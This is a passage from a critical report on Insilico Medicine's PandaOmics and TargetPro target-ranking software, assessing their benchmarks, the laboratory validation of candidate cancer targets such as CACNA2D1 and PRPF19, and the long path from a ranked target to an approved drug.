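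Chung and colleagues report that the 23 PandaOmics models in their cancer study went through this kind of test before being weighted equally. This supports the individual models, but it doesn't show that equal weighting is the best way to combine them.

The test works only if every input is as it was at the cut-off. Later papers are easy to leave out, but later additions to a map of protein interactions are harder to remove. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* examined 433 targets of drugs approved since 2000 and identified when new evidence linking each target to its disease peaked. Until about 2015, most kinds of evidence tended to peak after the drug's approval, though for animal studies this was true only until about 2005. A successful drug attracts research on its target, so a test that ignored dates would let the software use evidence that nobody had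 when the target was chosen.

The Time Machine benchmark counts a gene as a success once a drug against it enters a trial, whether or not the drug works, so even a perfect result can't show that a target was good. MET and TIGIT would both count as successes in GEC, although large trials of drugs against them failed. A good target that no company has tested would count as a miss. Companies also read the same papers and follow the same trends as everyone else, so a score that measures attention could predict their choices without reflecting any biology.

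Researchers outside Insilico ran a similar test for *Immunotherapy drug target identification using machine learning and patient-derived tumour explant validation*. They froze their data in 2019, then searched a trial registry in November 2023 for targets that had since entered early immunotherapy trials. They found 48 and compared the model's scores for them with its scores for 1,000 random sets of genes. They also added a useful check of whether the model could tell targets of approved drugs from those still in trials, which is closer to testing whether a drug against the target works. One part of the system could score only 36 of the 48 new targets because data were missing for the rest. Missing data are a general problem for such tests, since the genes with the least data are often the newest targets.

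### Precision at K

Insilico built TargetPro, its newer model for combining PandaOmics scores, together with TargetBench 1.0, a benchmark for comparing it with other systems. The study of both, *Advancing Target Discovery Through Disease-Specific Integration of Multi-Modal Target Identification Models*, came out as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal Scientific Reports in 2026. Its main measure is precision at K:

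precision at K = correct genes among the first K ÷ K

A gene counts as correct if it is a known clinical target for the disease. Suppose a disease has 40 such targets, and 14 of them are among the first 20 genes on a list. Precision at 20 is the share of those 20 genes that are correct, 14 ÷ 20, or 70 per cent. Recall is the share of all known targets that are among the 20, 14 ÷ 40, or 35 per cent. Insilico Medicine (2025) first described TargetPro's result as a "clinical target retrieval rate", which sounds like recall. In April 2026, the company called the same figure precision at top K, where K is the number of top-ranked genes checked (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Precision and recall are equal only when K is the number of known targets.

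Precision at K ignores the order of the first K genes. Suppose two lists of four genes each contain two correct ones, ranked first and second in one list and third and fourth in the other. Both lists have a precision at 4 of 50 per cent. Average precision accounts for order by averaging the precision at each correct gene's position, which gives 1 for the first list and (1/3 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.42 for the second.

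A bigger problem for a search like MSK's is that the benchmark gives no credit for untested targets. If the software named HER2, claudin 18.2, FGFR2b, MET and TIGIT as its five targets in GEC, its precision at 5 would be 100 per cent, because all five have reached large trials. But two of them failed, one has disappointed, and Janjigian's group would learn nothing from the list. If the software replaced MET with an untested gene that later led to a cure, its score would fall to 80 per cent.

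### What TargetPro scored

TargetPro's 38 diseases fall into five groups: cancers and metabolic, immune, fibrotic and neurological diseases. Its figure in the table covers all five.

| System | Precision at K |
|---|---|
| TargetPro | 71.6% |
| Language models | About 15 to 40% |
| Open Targets | Just under 20% |

The language models included GPT-4o, Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical papers. Their results got worse when Insilico asked for longer lists, while TargetPro's stayed steady. In 2025 the company said TargetPro did two to three times better than its competitors. The April release puts its lead over the language models alone at 1.7 to 5.5 times, which implies that they scored between 13 and 42 per cent.

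All these figures are far above chance. If 100 of 20,000 genes were clinical targets for a disease, a random list would have a precision of 0.5 per cent. TargetPro also did much better than the individual omics and text scores, so learning how to combine them evidently helped.

The comparison with the other systems is less even. Insilico trained TargetPro on examples of clinical targets but used the general language models as they were. Open Targets is a public database that collects evidence linking genes to diseases, and a gene with strong genetic evidence can rank highly in it even if no trial has ever targeted that gene. The database also normally counts existing drugs as evidence, so its benchmark score would depend heavily on whether Insilico left that evidence in. If it did, a result below 20 per cent is surprising.

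Insilico's announcements and the study's abstract don't name the 38 diseases, so stomach or oesophageal cancer may or may not have been among them. The result for GEC could be well above or below the overall figure. Cancers share many targets, which should help, but a model trained mostly on common cancers might miss targets specific to GEC.

### How much of the answer was in the inputs

Insilico trained TargetPro on clinical-stage targets and scored it on how well it finds clinical-stage targets. This is normal in machine learning, as long as the developers keep the test cases out of the training data. The announcements and the abstract don't explain how Insilico did this. There are several common methods, and the meaning of the score depends on which one Insilico used.

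| What the developers hide | Example | What a high score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Some pairs of genes and diseases | HER2 in stomach cancer, but not in breast cancer | The model can carry a known target over to a related disease |
| Every entry for some genes | HER2 in all diseases | The model can recognise a target it has never seen as one |
| All data after a date | Trials and papers from 2016 onwards | The model could have predicted later trials |

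TargetPro's inputs can also reveal which genes are clinical targets. According to the 2025 release, its data include clinical trial records and scientific papers. If a company starts a stomach cancer trial of a drug that targets a particular gene, the trial record and papers about it can raise that gene's text scores. TargetPro could then identify the gene as a clinical target even if the developers had hidden its label. Insilico may have removed such records for the test, but it doesn't mention doing so in the announcements.

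When Insilico Medicine launched a paid benchmarking service in 2026, it complained that most public AI benchmarks suffer from "severe data contamination", with models scoring well because they had memorised the test questions. TargetPro should be checked for the same problem.

Insilico used SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs, to find out which scores influenced TargetPro most. Suppose the model gives a gene a 10 per cent chance of being a clinical target when it has no scores. The chance is 50 per cent with only the attention score, 20 per cent with only the expression score and 70 per cent with both. The attention score adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 45. The expression score adds 10 or 20, so its share is 15, and the two shares add up to the full rise of 60 points.

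Matrix factorisation and the attention score had the most influence in all five disease groups. Matrix factorisation works from known links between genes and diseases. The attention score presumably measures how much researchers write about a gene, like PandaOmics's other text scores, and is unrelated to the "attention" mechanism inside language models. Both scores tend to favour genes that people have already studied.

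Omics data mattered more in cancer than in other diseases. This is the most encouraging detail for the MSK project, which mainly contributes omics data. It also makes biological sense, because dozens of copies of the HER2 gene in a tumour are a direct clue of a kind that few other diseases offer.

Insilico concluded that TargetPro learns "biologically relevant, disease-specific patterns" rather than following fixed rules. The differences between disease groups support the claim that it doesn't follow fixed rules. SHAP can't establish that the patterns are biologically relevant, because it shows which inputs the model used but not why they were informative. For example, a large number of papers about a target may predict that it is a clinical target only because its trial led to those papers.

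Models that predict clinical targets from existing evidence predate TargetPro. Ferrero, Dunham and Sanseau (2017), in *In silico prediction of novel therapeutic targets using gene–disease association data*, trained four kinds of model on Open Targets data to predict which targets were "actively being pursued by pharmaceutical companies" or already on the market. That wording describes what such a model learns better than Insilico's statement that TargetPro finds targets "with a high likelihood of clinical success", because by Insilico's own figure nearly 90 per cent of drug candidates fail in clinical trials.

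### Novel targets that already have drugs

TargetBench also assesses the new candidates each system proposes. Of TargetPro's candidates, 95.7 per cent had a known three-dimensional protein structure, compared with 60 to 91 per cent for the language models. TargetBench classed 86.5 per cent of them as druggable, compared with 39 to 70 per cent for the other systems. TargetPro's candidates had an average of more than 500 published sets of laboratory test data each, 1.4 times as many as those from the other systems. Of TargetPro's candidates, 46 per cent were already targets of approved drugs for other diseases.

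TargetPro's novel candidates were about 13 times as likely to have an approved drug as a random protein-coding gene, and about three times as likely as a random druggable one. Approved drugs act on only 716 distinct targets, according to the summary of a review that Insilico Medicine (2026) published in April. That is less than 4 per cent of the roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, and about 16 per cent of the 4,500 that the company considers druggable. Many of the "novel" candidates are new only to the disease, as HCK was in the endometriosis study.

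Insilico has reasons to reward these properties. A known structure helps chemists design a drug, and published tests make the first experiments easier. If an approved drug exists, doctors can try it in a second disease without waiting for a new molecule. The review also describes choosing a target as a balance between novelty, which offers the chance of a first drug of its kind, and confidence, which comes from earlier work.

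For patients, this is a reasonable position. HER2 was a target in breast cancer before it became one in stomach cancer, and people whose GEC has stopped responding to treatment can't wait ten years for a new molecule. But these measures describe the gene, not its role in the disease. A protein with a known structure, 500 sets of test data and an approved drug for arthritis would score equally well as a novel target for GEC or for asthma. So these figures suggest that TargetPro's candidates would be convenient to work on, but they provide little evidence that the candidates are the right targets.

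### Newer models and TargetBench 2.0

In April 2026 Insilico announced TargetPro 2.0 and TargetBench 2.0, which cover 100 diseases in ten areas of medicine. The new areas include cardiovascular, eye, reproductive and mental health disorders. The benchmark now uses average precision and rates how clearly researchers understand a target's mechanism and how much commercial potential it has. Commercial potential helps a company decide where to invest, but a target with high commercial potential can still be wrong. The announcement includes no scores for the new version.

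The language models in the published comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. By May 2026, the public leaderboards on Insilico's benchmark portal included newer models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to the directory entry *ScienceAIBench* (2026). The leaderboards did not include Insilico's own models, so they didn't show whether TargetPro was still ahead. Its lead has probably shrunk, at least over models that can search papers and databases before they answer.

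Insilico also has a commercial interest in how language models perform, because in January 2026 it launched a service that trains other companies' models for drug discovery. In *New "AI GYM for Science" dramatically boosts the biological and chemical intelligence* (2026), Insilico Medicine reported that models trained this way ranked first on TargetBench for finding novel targets, but it gave no scores. The same day, Fortune (2026) quoted Zhavoronkov saying that generalist models "fail miserably" on scientific benchmarks and are "basically worse than random". That is untrue on TargetBench, where even the weakest language model scored far above chance.

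Insilico Medicine designed TargetBench, trained the winning model and sells training that raises scores on the test. In an April release, the company classed TargetBench among its "proprietary benchmarks" (Insilico Medicine, 2026). The results may still be correct, and the company has made version 1.0 public, so others can check at least part of the work. In August, it also launched a public index of known flaws in drug discovery benchmarks, including TargetBench. Zhavoronkov said that the company preferred open criticism to claiming "a neutrality we cannot prove". A rerun of the comparison by an independent group would be more useful than the index.

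### Tests by other groups

No outside group appears to have published such a rerun, or any comparable test of PandaOmics. *Target discovery and drug design in the era of artificial intelligence* (Fleming and Ivanov, 2026) includes PandaOmics in a table of representative tools, but a listing is not an evaluation. Other researchers have built benchmarks for related tasks, which at least indicate what a fair test of target ranking would need.

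*AssayBench* (2026) tests how well a model predicts which genes will matter in a laboratory screen. It divides the screens by year of publication, much as the Time Machine does. It also compares models with a very simple baseline, a list of the genes that came up most often in earlier screens of the same kind.

| Method | Precision at 100, test set | Precision at 100, "LaTest" set |
|---|---|---|
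| Gemini 3 Pro | 22.3% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.8% | 22.2% |
| List of frequent genes | 22.0% | 18.7% |

On the test set, the simple list nearly tied with Gemini 3 Pro and beat GPT-5.4. Genentech's *Benchmark leaderboard* attributes much of the list's success to screens for cell growth and survival, presumably because many cells need the same genes to live. The language models did better on the LaTest set, and they also led on the test set by a measure that gives more credit for ranking the right genes near the top. They had therefore learned more than which genes are popular, but less than their precision alone would suggest.

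TargetBench would benefit from a similar baseline, such as a list of genes ranked by the number of other diseases for which they are already clinical targets. A score of 60 per cent for that list would make TargetPro's 71.6 per cent much less impressive, while a score of 20 per cent would considerably strengthen the case for TargetPro.

The developers of *Medea*, an AI agent for finding treatments, test whether agents can choose targets for a particular type of cell. The benchmark covers 29 cell types in five diseases, including two cancers but not GEC. Cell-specific targets would be relevant to MSK's biopsies, which mix cancer cells with healthy ones. Scale Labs tests AI agents on 82 drug discovery tasks, from identifying targets to searching patents, and found that any one agent could complete only about half of them. The result is limited evidence about target ranking specifically, but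 it is a reason to check the work of agents such as PandaClaw.

*DrugTargetWorld* (2026) deals most directly with the bias towards famous genes. It uses simulated patient data in which its developers chose which proteins cause the disease. The proteins have names like PROT_1606, so a model can't look them up or remember them. In one run, an AI agent spent a simulated budget of $2 million on experiments and then identified exactly the three proteins that cause the disease. It also rejected a protein that had a strong association with the disease but no effect in the experiments. It scored 81.67 out of 100, partly because it scored zero on a component called discrimination.

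One successful run doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and a simulation is simpler than a tumour. But Insilico could use the same approach to test PandaOmics's omics scores separately from its other scores. An invented protein has no papers, grants or famous researchers associated with it, so the software would have to rank it on the patient data alone.

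## What happened when its cancer targets were tested in the laboratory?

The PandaOmics cancer target with the most published laboratory evidence is the gene *CACNA2D1*. When researchers disabled it in cells from a cancer of the upper throat, the cells became about half as active, and the tumours they formed in mice stayed smaller. Other targets have been tested less thoroughly or not yet tested. The studies show that the software can find a target worth testing, but none compared its choices with a list made by experts, so it is unknown whether it finds more such targets than people would.

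### How researchers test a target

The simplest test is to stain patients' tissue for the protein, as pathologists do for HER2. This shows where the protein is, but not whether the tumour needs it.

To test whether cancer cells need a protein, researchers reduce or remove it. In a knockdown, they add short pieces of RNA that destroy the RNA made from the protein's gene, which lowers the amount of protein for a few days. In a knockout, they permanently disable the gene by cutting it, usually with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Both methods can also affect other genes, so researchers use several RNA sequences that target different parts of the same gene, along with control sequences that match no human gene. A better check is a rescue experiment, in which they give the cells a new copy of the gene that the tool can't affect. If the cells recover, the loss of that gene caused the damage.

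The next step is usually to grow a tumour in mice. Mice that accept human tumours lack much of their immune system, so the test will miss any effect that depends on the missing immune cells. A knockout also removes the protein completely and only from the cancer cells, while a drug usually blocks part of the protein's activity and reaches healthy organs too.

### From nine datasets to one gene

Chung and colleagues, from the University of Hong Kong, Insilico and Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, looked for new drug targets in nasopharyngeal cancer, which starts behind the nose and is most common in southern China and Southeast Asia. Most cases there involve Epstein-Barr virus, as some stomach cancers do.

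The team began with nine public datasets of RNA measurements. Gastroesophageal tumours contain many immune cells, so the team kept only the four datasets with a median tumour purity of at least 60 per cent. These contained 153 tumours and 41 healthy samples. In all four, 1,431 genes were more active in tumours and 1,040 were less active. The threshold is sensible, but it removed more than half of the datasets, and the resulting targets may be less suitable for patients whose tumours contain many immune cells.

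The researchers then checked the genes in cell lines, which are cancer cells that laboratories keep growing for years. A cell line contains no immune cells, so a gene that is more active in both the lines and the biopsies is probably more active in the cancer cells themselves. This check left 176 genes with higher activity and 102 with lower activity.

PandaOmics scored genes with its 23 models, and filtering left the team with 100 novel targets. It is unclear how much of the narrowing the software did. Chung and colleagues describe a ranking based on the four patient datasets in their methods, but their workflow diagram shows that only genes that had changed in both patients and cell lines went into the software. If the diagram is right, PandaOmics picked 100 genes out of 278, a much easier task than picking them out of 20,000.

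The team chose five genes for closer study.

| Gene | Rank | What the researchers knew or found |
|---|---|---|
| *PTGS2* | 5 | Already the subject of three trials in this cancer; included to check the method |
| *CACNA2D1* | 10 | Active in cancer cells with the virus, but not in those without it |
| *ROBO1* | 38 | Protein also plentiful in normal cells |
| *NTRK2* | 46 | Already linked to the spread of this cancer |
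| *DUSP10* | 171 | Active in cancer cells with the virus, but not in those without it |

People made this selection by looking for genes that changed in the same direction in every dataset, checking which cell types expressed them, and reading the literature on safety and mechanism. They also required a gene to rank in the top 100. *DUSP10* falls outside the top 100 in the table, but those ranks may date from before the filters were applied.

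The researchers chose *CACNA2D1* from the five more because of laboratory work than because of its rank. Epstein-Barr virus keeps its DNA in the cell as small circles, which can attach to human DNA and activate nearby enhancers, stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity. The researchers mapped these contacts by joining pieces of DNA that lay close together in the cell and then sequencing them. Of 14 druggable genes that were near such contacts and more active in tumours, *ROBO1* and *CACNA2D1* had the most contacts. The researchers then ruled out *ROBO1* because normal cells also had its protein.

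Chung and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.994 between the number of viral contacts and the amount of CACNA2D1 protein, but this is based on only three cell lines. With three data points, two unrelated measurements would show a correlation at least this strong about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers acknowledge that direct evidence would require removing the stretch of DNA where the virus attaches and seeing whether the gene becomes less active.

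As with claudin 18.2, a search through DNA alone would probably have missed *CACNA2D1*. Sequencing had found only one mutation in the gene. Sixty of 216 tumours had an abnormal number of copies of it, but this made no significant difference to its activity.

### The gene in patients' tumours

The researchers next checked *CACNA2D1* in samples that had played no part in the ranking.

| Measurement | Tumour samples | Normal samples | p-value |
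|---|---|---|---|
| RNA in whole biopsies | 77 | 5 | 0.041 |
| RNA in selected areas of tissue slides | 54 | 6 | 0.018 |
| RNA in single cells | 2 | 1 | 0.048 |
| Protein staining | 3 | 3, from the same patients | Not given |

All four results point the same way, which is encouraging, but none is strong evidence by itself. The first two comparisons have only five or six normal samples. The third covers many cells but only three people, so it is weak evidence about patients in general. In the staining test, the tumour was darker than the neighbouring normal tissue in all three patients, which would happen one time in eight if there were no real difference. The pathologist did not know which group each slide belonged to, but tumour tissue is usually recognisable under a microscope.

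The paper also contains two careless inconsistencies. In the abstract, Chung and colleagues give a p-value below 0.01 for the patient samples, but all three p-values in their results are higher. In the text they say the whole biopsies came from four hospitals in Hong Kong, but in the figure caption they attribute them to a public dataset from Guangzhou. If the caption is right, this was another analysis of existing data, not a test in newly recruited patients. It would still be an independent check, because the dataset was not among the original nine.

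### Removing the gene from cancer cells

For the knockout, the team used the C666 cell line, which had the highest activity of *CACNA2D1*. This gave the experiment the best chance of showing an effect, but results from one cell line can't show how many patients' tumours would respond. The researchers designed three CRISPR sequences to target different parts of the gene, plus two controls.

The researchers measured the cells' metabolic activity with a dye that living cells convert into a coloured substance. After two days and again after four, the knockout cells were about half as active as the controls (p < 0.0001). This evidence is much stronger than the tissue results. The test can't show whether the cells died, divided more slowly or just became less active, but any of these would be useful against a cancer. The knockout had less effect on the cells' ability to move. Control cells closed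 a gap scratched in a layer of cells only about 1.2 times as well as knockout cells.

The team then injected four million cells under the skin of each mouse and measured the tumours for about four weeks. Tumours from the control cells grew significantly larger, but the paper is unclear about how much larger. In the abstract, Chung and colleagues write that tumours "shrank by one-third" without the gene, while in the results they describe the control tumours as at least twice as large after the first week. That would make the tumours without the gene at least 50 per cent smaller, so "by one-third" may be a mistake for "to one-third". The methods section does not give the number of mice.

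The researchers removed the gene before they put the cells into the mice, so the experiment showed that cells without it form smaller tumours. It did not test whether removing the gene shrinks an existing tumour, and patients already have a tumour when treatment starts. To test this, researchers could let the tumours grow first and then either switch the gene off or give the mice a drug against its protein.

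Chung and colleagues call *CACNA2D1* an oncogene, a gene that helps make a cell cancerous when it is overactive. The usual test for an oncogene is to make the gene overactive in normal cells and see whether they start to behave like cancer cells. Their experiments support the narrower conclusion that one line of cancer cells grows better with the gene than without it. They also did not report a rescue experiment, which would restore the gene to see whether growth recovers, although using several CRISPR sequences makes it less likely that the result came from an accidental effect on another gene.

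Most deaths from nasopharyngeal cancer come from tumours that return or spread, and the team had no animal model of how the cancer spreads. The common cell lines rarely spread in mice, and the cavity behind a mouse's nose is so small that implanting tumours there is difficult. The researchers suggest using organoids, or mice with parts of a human immune system, in future work.

### Why the drug result says less about *CACNA2D1*

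Treating C666 cells for three days with a compound called JQ1 cut their growth by 85 per cent, the largest figure in the study. JQ1 blocks BRD4, a protein that sits on enhancers throughout the genome and helps switch on the genes they control. The treatment made *CACNA2D1* and other calcium-signalling genes less active, but JQ1 also suppresses many unrelated genes. In many cancers these include *MYC*, which drives cell growth, so the 85 per cent fall does not measure the effect of blocking CACNA2D1.

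Knocking out *CACNA2D1* reduced the cells' activity to about 50% of the untreated level, while JQ1 reduced it to about 15%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments measured slightly different things over different periods. But it suggests that much of JQ1's effect came from other genes, and that the drug might have worked nearly as well if *CACNA2D1* had played no role.

Two further experiments could separate the effects. Researchers could give JQ1 to the knockout cells. If growth fell by the same proportion as in normal C666 cells, the drug's effect would not depend on *CACNA2D1*. They could also add a copy of the gene controlled by a DNA switch that JQ1 doesn't affect. If those cells kept growing during treatment, the loss of *CACNA2D1* would explain much of the result.

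An even more direct test would use gabapentin and pregabalin, which doctors prescribe for nerve pain and epilepsy and which bind to the CACNA2D1 protein. Chung and colleagues mention trials of both drugs for pain in cancer patients but don't report testing either on their cells. A positive result would be valuable because doctors already know how to use the drugs safely, though a negative one wouldn't rule the target out, since the drugs may not block whatever the protein does in a tumour.

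CACNA2D1 is also less new than "novel target" suggests. Chung and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked high levels of it to poor survival in stomach, breast and ovarian cancer, and one that connected it to the growth of stomach tumours. This makes it an obvious gene for the MSK project to check, and a place near the top of a GEC ranking would hardly be a discovery.

### The closest parallel to the MSK project

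In August 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a study with the University of Chicago and Johns Hopkins University that more closely resembles the MSK project. It focuses on a rare cancer that develops from inverted papilloma, a benign growth in the lining of the nose and sinuses. According to the Cleveland Clinic, 5% to 10% of these growths become cancerous. *Molecular Basis and Rationale for the Use of Targeted Agents and Immunotherapy* reports that all cancers of the nose and sinuses together affect about one person in 100,000 a year, and that none had an approved targeted drug when the review was published.

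The researchers compared matched samples of normal tissue, benign papilloma and invasive cancer. They sequenced the exome, RNA and mitochondrial DNA. They found a series of small changes in cell division, immune signals, metabolism and the material between cells, but no single mutation stood out as the cause of the change to cancer.

Matched samples are especially useful when there are few patients. Suppose a gene's activity in normal tissue is 50, 100 and 200 in three people, and 100, 200 and 400 in their cancers. The two groups overlap so much that comparing their averages would prove little, but the activity doubled in each person. MSK's samples from before and after treatment would have the same advantage, although the treatment itself changes the tissue, which makes the comparison harder.

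PandaOmics combined the RNA results with existing information on pathways, protein interactions, genetics and druggability. It produced one group of protein targets that already have approved drugs and another of new targets for future drugs. The release describes no direct role for the study's own exome data in the ranking. This matches the software's published description, and MSK's DNA data may also have little effect on the GEC ranking.

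Insilico did not name the targets or give the number of patients in its announcement. Studies of this disease are usually small. *Comparative transcriptome analysis of sinonasal inverted papilloma and associated squamous cell carcinoma* covered 37 patients, and *Targeted gene expression profiling of inverted papilloma* measured 2,560 RNA transcripts in 24 samples. Both compared benign growths with cancers, so Insilico's claim to the "first comprehensive" molecular study is fair only if it refers to combining DNA and RNA data.

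The company acknowledges that the targets still need experimental and clinical validation. Zhavoronkov said the study produced "actionable therapeutic hypotheses". A ranked list from a few dozen patients at most would be especially prone to chance findings, and having few patients also means having few cell lines and mice in which to test the targets. MSK is better placed to test them because it already has a collection of GEC tumours growing in mice.

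### Liver and colorectal cancer

A study of liver cancer tested more genes than the nasopharyngeal study, but less thoroughly. Insilico Medicine's *The Two-Front War Against Cancer and Aging* summarises the work, which appeared in the journal npj Aging in 2025. The company wanted targets that would both slow the cancer and calm senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but stay alive and can release inflammatory signals that help a tumour grow.

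PandaOmics analysed 11 datasets with 1,047 liver cancers and 563 healthy samples. The researchers compared the results with lists of genes linked to senescence, which left 35 high-confidence candidates and 14 with a newly proposed link to senescence. They then knocked down 23 genes in cell cultures. Most of the knockdowns made cancer cells grow less and form fewer colonies. Only the knockdowns of *PRPF19* and *MAPK9* also reduced the activity of senescence genes while sparing normal cells.

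Cells need many of their genes to grow, whatever the disease, so success with most of 23 genes is less impressive than it sounds. *PRPF19*, for example, helps cells process RNA and repair DNA, and *PRPF19 modulates morphology and growth behavior in a cell culture model* describes it as essential and active throughout the body. Losing it would be expected to harm cancer cells. The important result is therefore that normal cells survived the knockdown, and researchers would need to repeat the test in many healthy cell types before calling the target safe.

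The effect of lowering PRPF19 seems to depend on the type of cell. Insilico found that it reduced signs of senescence. That agrees with *Prp19 Facilitated p21-Dependent Senescence of Hepatocellular Carcinoma Cells*, in which the protein promoted senescence in a line of liver cells. However, the skin study cites evidence that knocking down PRPF19 pushes human fibroblasts, the cells that build connective tissue, towards senescence. A drug that reduces senescence in the liver might therefore increase it in the skin.

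Scientists had also proposed *PRPF19* as a target before. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Prp19 facilitates invasion of hepatocellular carcinoma via p38 mitogen-activated protein kinase/Twist1 pathway*, found high levels of the protein in most liver cancers and showed that it helped the cells invade, in dishes and in living animals. *An Integrated Analysis of the Identified PRPF19 as an Onco-immunological Biomarker* had recommended it as a liver cancer target based on public data. The software's choice was reasonable, but a specialist who had read these papers could have made it too. PandaOmics also draws on the literature, so these papers may have contributed to the gene's high ranking.

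It is easier to design drugs for *MAPK9* because it encodes a kinase, and chemists have long experience with kinases. But its pathway can promote inflammation, help a cell cope with stress or cause the cell to die, and blocking it would be a mistake in a tumour where it causes cell death. Insilico's account of the study describes tests in cell cultures but none in animals.

The fourth study worked in the opposite direction, from a drug to its target. In *NDRG1 expression in cancers confers dependence on DNA damage repair*, Mkrtchyan, Veviorskiy and colleagues (2026) looked for compounds that interfere with DNA repair by comparing the RNA changes that follow DNA damage with records of how cells respond to various compounds. The comparison pointed to quinacrine, an old malaria drug. To find out how it worked, they knocked down 582 DNA repair genes, one at a time, in bone cancer cells and then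 added quinacrine. Further experiments led them to the protein NDRG1. Quinacrine separates NDRG1 from a partner protein, and the cell then breaks down other proteins it needs for DNA repair.

The team tested quinacrine on more than 130 cell lines from 28 types of cancer, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). Lines with more NDRG1 tended to be more sensitive. Colorectal cancer cells were especially vulnerable, most of all those with high NDRG1 and mutations in the repair genes *MLH1* and *PARP3*. Such a combination is called synthetic lethality, in which a cell can survive either of two faults but not both. MTAP-deficient tumours depend on MAT2A in a similar way.

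This is stronger evidence than the JQ1 result because the colorectal cells were also harmed when the researchers reduced NDRG1 genetically, so it doesn't depend only on a drug that may act on many proteins. The finding could matter for GEC too, because loss of *MLH1* is a common cause of microsatellite instability in stomach tumours. But *Phosphorylation disrupts the interaction between the intrinsically disordered region*, a study of the protein's structure, lists NDRG1 as a suppressor of metastasis in colorectal cancer and as a cancer-promoting protein in stomach cancer. In colorectal patients, a drug against NDRG1 might kill some cancer cells and help others to spread.

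The NDRG1 study is weak evidence for PandaOmics. Insilico's announcement doesn't mention the software. The researchers found the target through laboratory experiments and used computation to select the drug. The study is part of the company's cancer research, but it isn't an example of successful target ranking.

### The missing comparison

Insilico staff co-wrote all four studies, and some of the partnerships are old. *A Global Collaboration in Precision Oncology and DNA Repair Disorders* describes the company's earlier project with the universities of Copenhagen and Chicago. These ties don't make the experiments wrong. University laboratories have their own reputations to protect, and Chung's team reported that *ROBO1* looked unsuitable. But companies and academics both tend to publish the targets that worked, so outsiders can't tell how many highly ranked genes failed in unpublished experiments.

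The larger problem is that none of the studies included a comparison group. Chung and colleagues knocked out the gene ranked tenth, but not the gene ranked five-thousandth or one that an expert on nasopharyngeal cancer had picked without the software. If knocking out either of those had also halved activity, the ranking would have added nothing. In the liver study, the company could have knocked down 23 equally active genes, chosen at random, for comparison with its 23 candidates.

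A fair test in GEC might compare three lists of genes, one from PandaOmics, one from a panel of specialists, and one drawn at random from genes that are equally active in the tumours. A laboratory that didn't know which list each gene came from would knock out all of them in the same cancer cells and in healthy cells. A gene would count as a hit if its loss harmed the cancer cells much more than the healthy ones.

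The lists would have to be fairly long. If 12 of the software's 20 genes were hits and 8 of the experts' 20, the difference could easily be luck, with a p-value of about 0.3. If each list had 100 genes, with 60 hits against 40, the p-value would be about 0.007. Testing that many genes is manageable because modern CRISPR screens can test hundreds at once. Researchers could also get a first answer without new experiments by looking up both lists in published screens of stomach and oesophageal cancer cells.

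Such a test would not fairly assess targets for antibody-drug conjugates, because these targets needn't drive the cancer. They would need a separate comparison of how much of each protein is in tumours and in healthy organs. For both comparisons, the partners would have to finalise the lists before the experiments began and publish the failures as well as the successes.

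## How far is a ranked target from a treatment?

Even after a target passes its laboratory tests, a treatment based on it is usually ten years or more away, and most targets never lead to one. Someone first has to make a drug that acts on the target, and only about one in twenty cancer drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The PandaOmics target furthest along in drug development is TNIK, the enzyme that Insilico's lung drug rentosertib blocks. Rentosertib took about seven years to reach phase III, and nobody knows yet whether it works.

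### Choosing the type of drug

The choice of drug depends mostly on where the target sits in the cell. Claudin 18.2 is on the surface of many stomach tumour cells, while MAT2A, the enzyme that tumours without MTAP depend on, is inside the cell.

| Type of drug | What it needs from the target | Claudin 18.2 | MAT2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small molecule | A pocket that the molecule can fit into | Unlikely | Yes |
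| Antibody | A part outside the cell | Yes | No |
| Antibody-drug conjugate | A part outside the cell, and little of the protein on vital healthy tissue | Yes | No |
| Engineered immune cells | The same, with less room for error | Yes | No |

Enzymes usually have a pocket that holds the substances they work on, and a small molecule can block an enzyme by filling that pocket. Claudin 18.2 mainly holds cells together and has no obvious pocket, but an antibody can bind to its exposed surface. Antibodies are hundreds of times heavier than the active ingredients in most pills and normally can't cross a cell's outer membrane to reach a target inside, such as MAT2A.

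For an antibody-drug conjugate to work, the cell usually also has to pull the target inside, with the conjugate attached, before the toxic drug comes loose. A protein that stays on the surface may therefore suit a plain antibody better.

For a cell therapy, doctors take immune cells from the patient, and a laboratory adds a gene for a receptor that recognises the target. A Chinese trial compared one such therapy, satri-cel, with standard drugs in 156 patients who had claudin 18.2-positive cancer of the stomach or gastroesophageal junction and had already tried at least two treatments. The median time before the cancer grew or the patient died was 3.3 months for patients assigned to the cells and 1.8 months for those assigned to the drugs. But the cells take weeks to make, and 16 of the 104 patients assigned to them never received them. Engineered cells can also multiply in the body, so an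 attack on healthy tissue is harder to stop than a reaction to an antibody, which the body gradually clears.

Some cell therapies can recognise proteins from inside the cell, because cells display fragments of them on the surface, but they only work in patients with a matching tissue type. A pill is much simpler for a target like MAT2A.

### From a molecule to a trial

Once chemists have a preclinical candidate, toxicologists give rising doses of it to animals, usually a rodent and a larger species. They look for organ damage, changes in heart rhythm and damage to DNA. An antibody may need tests in monkeys, because it often doesn't recognise the mouse version of its target. Doctors use the results to set a starting dose for people and to decide which organs to watch.

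In phase I trials, doctors look mainly for a safe dose. Many of these trials use healthy volunteers, but cancer drugs are often too toxic for that, so the first participants are usually patients who have run out of other treatments. In phase II, doctors look for signs that the drug works, such as shrinking tumours. In phase III, they compare it with the standard treatment in hundreds of patients or more. For advanced cancer, the main question is usually whether patients given the new drug live longer.

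Phase II is often the first real test of a new target. A drug can be safe, reach the right tissue and block its protein almost completely, and still do nothing for the disease because the protein was the wrong target.

### Rentosertib from target to trial

Insilico searched for targets in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs, in about 2019. The company's scientists set PandaOmics to keep only kinases, and filtered for novelty and for proteins that small molecules can reach. TNIK ranked first among the kinases that remained, which is a weaker result than ranking first among all genes. PandaOmics proposed 20 targets for validation, according to an article by the company on Springer Nature Communities, and Insilico picked TNIK for thorough study.

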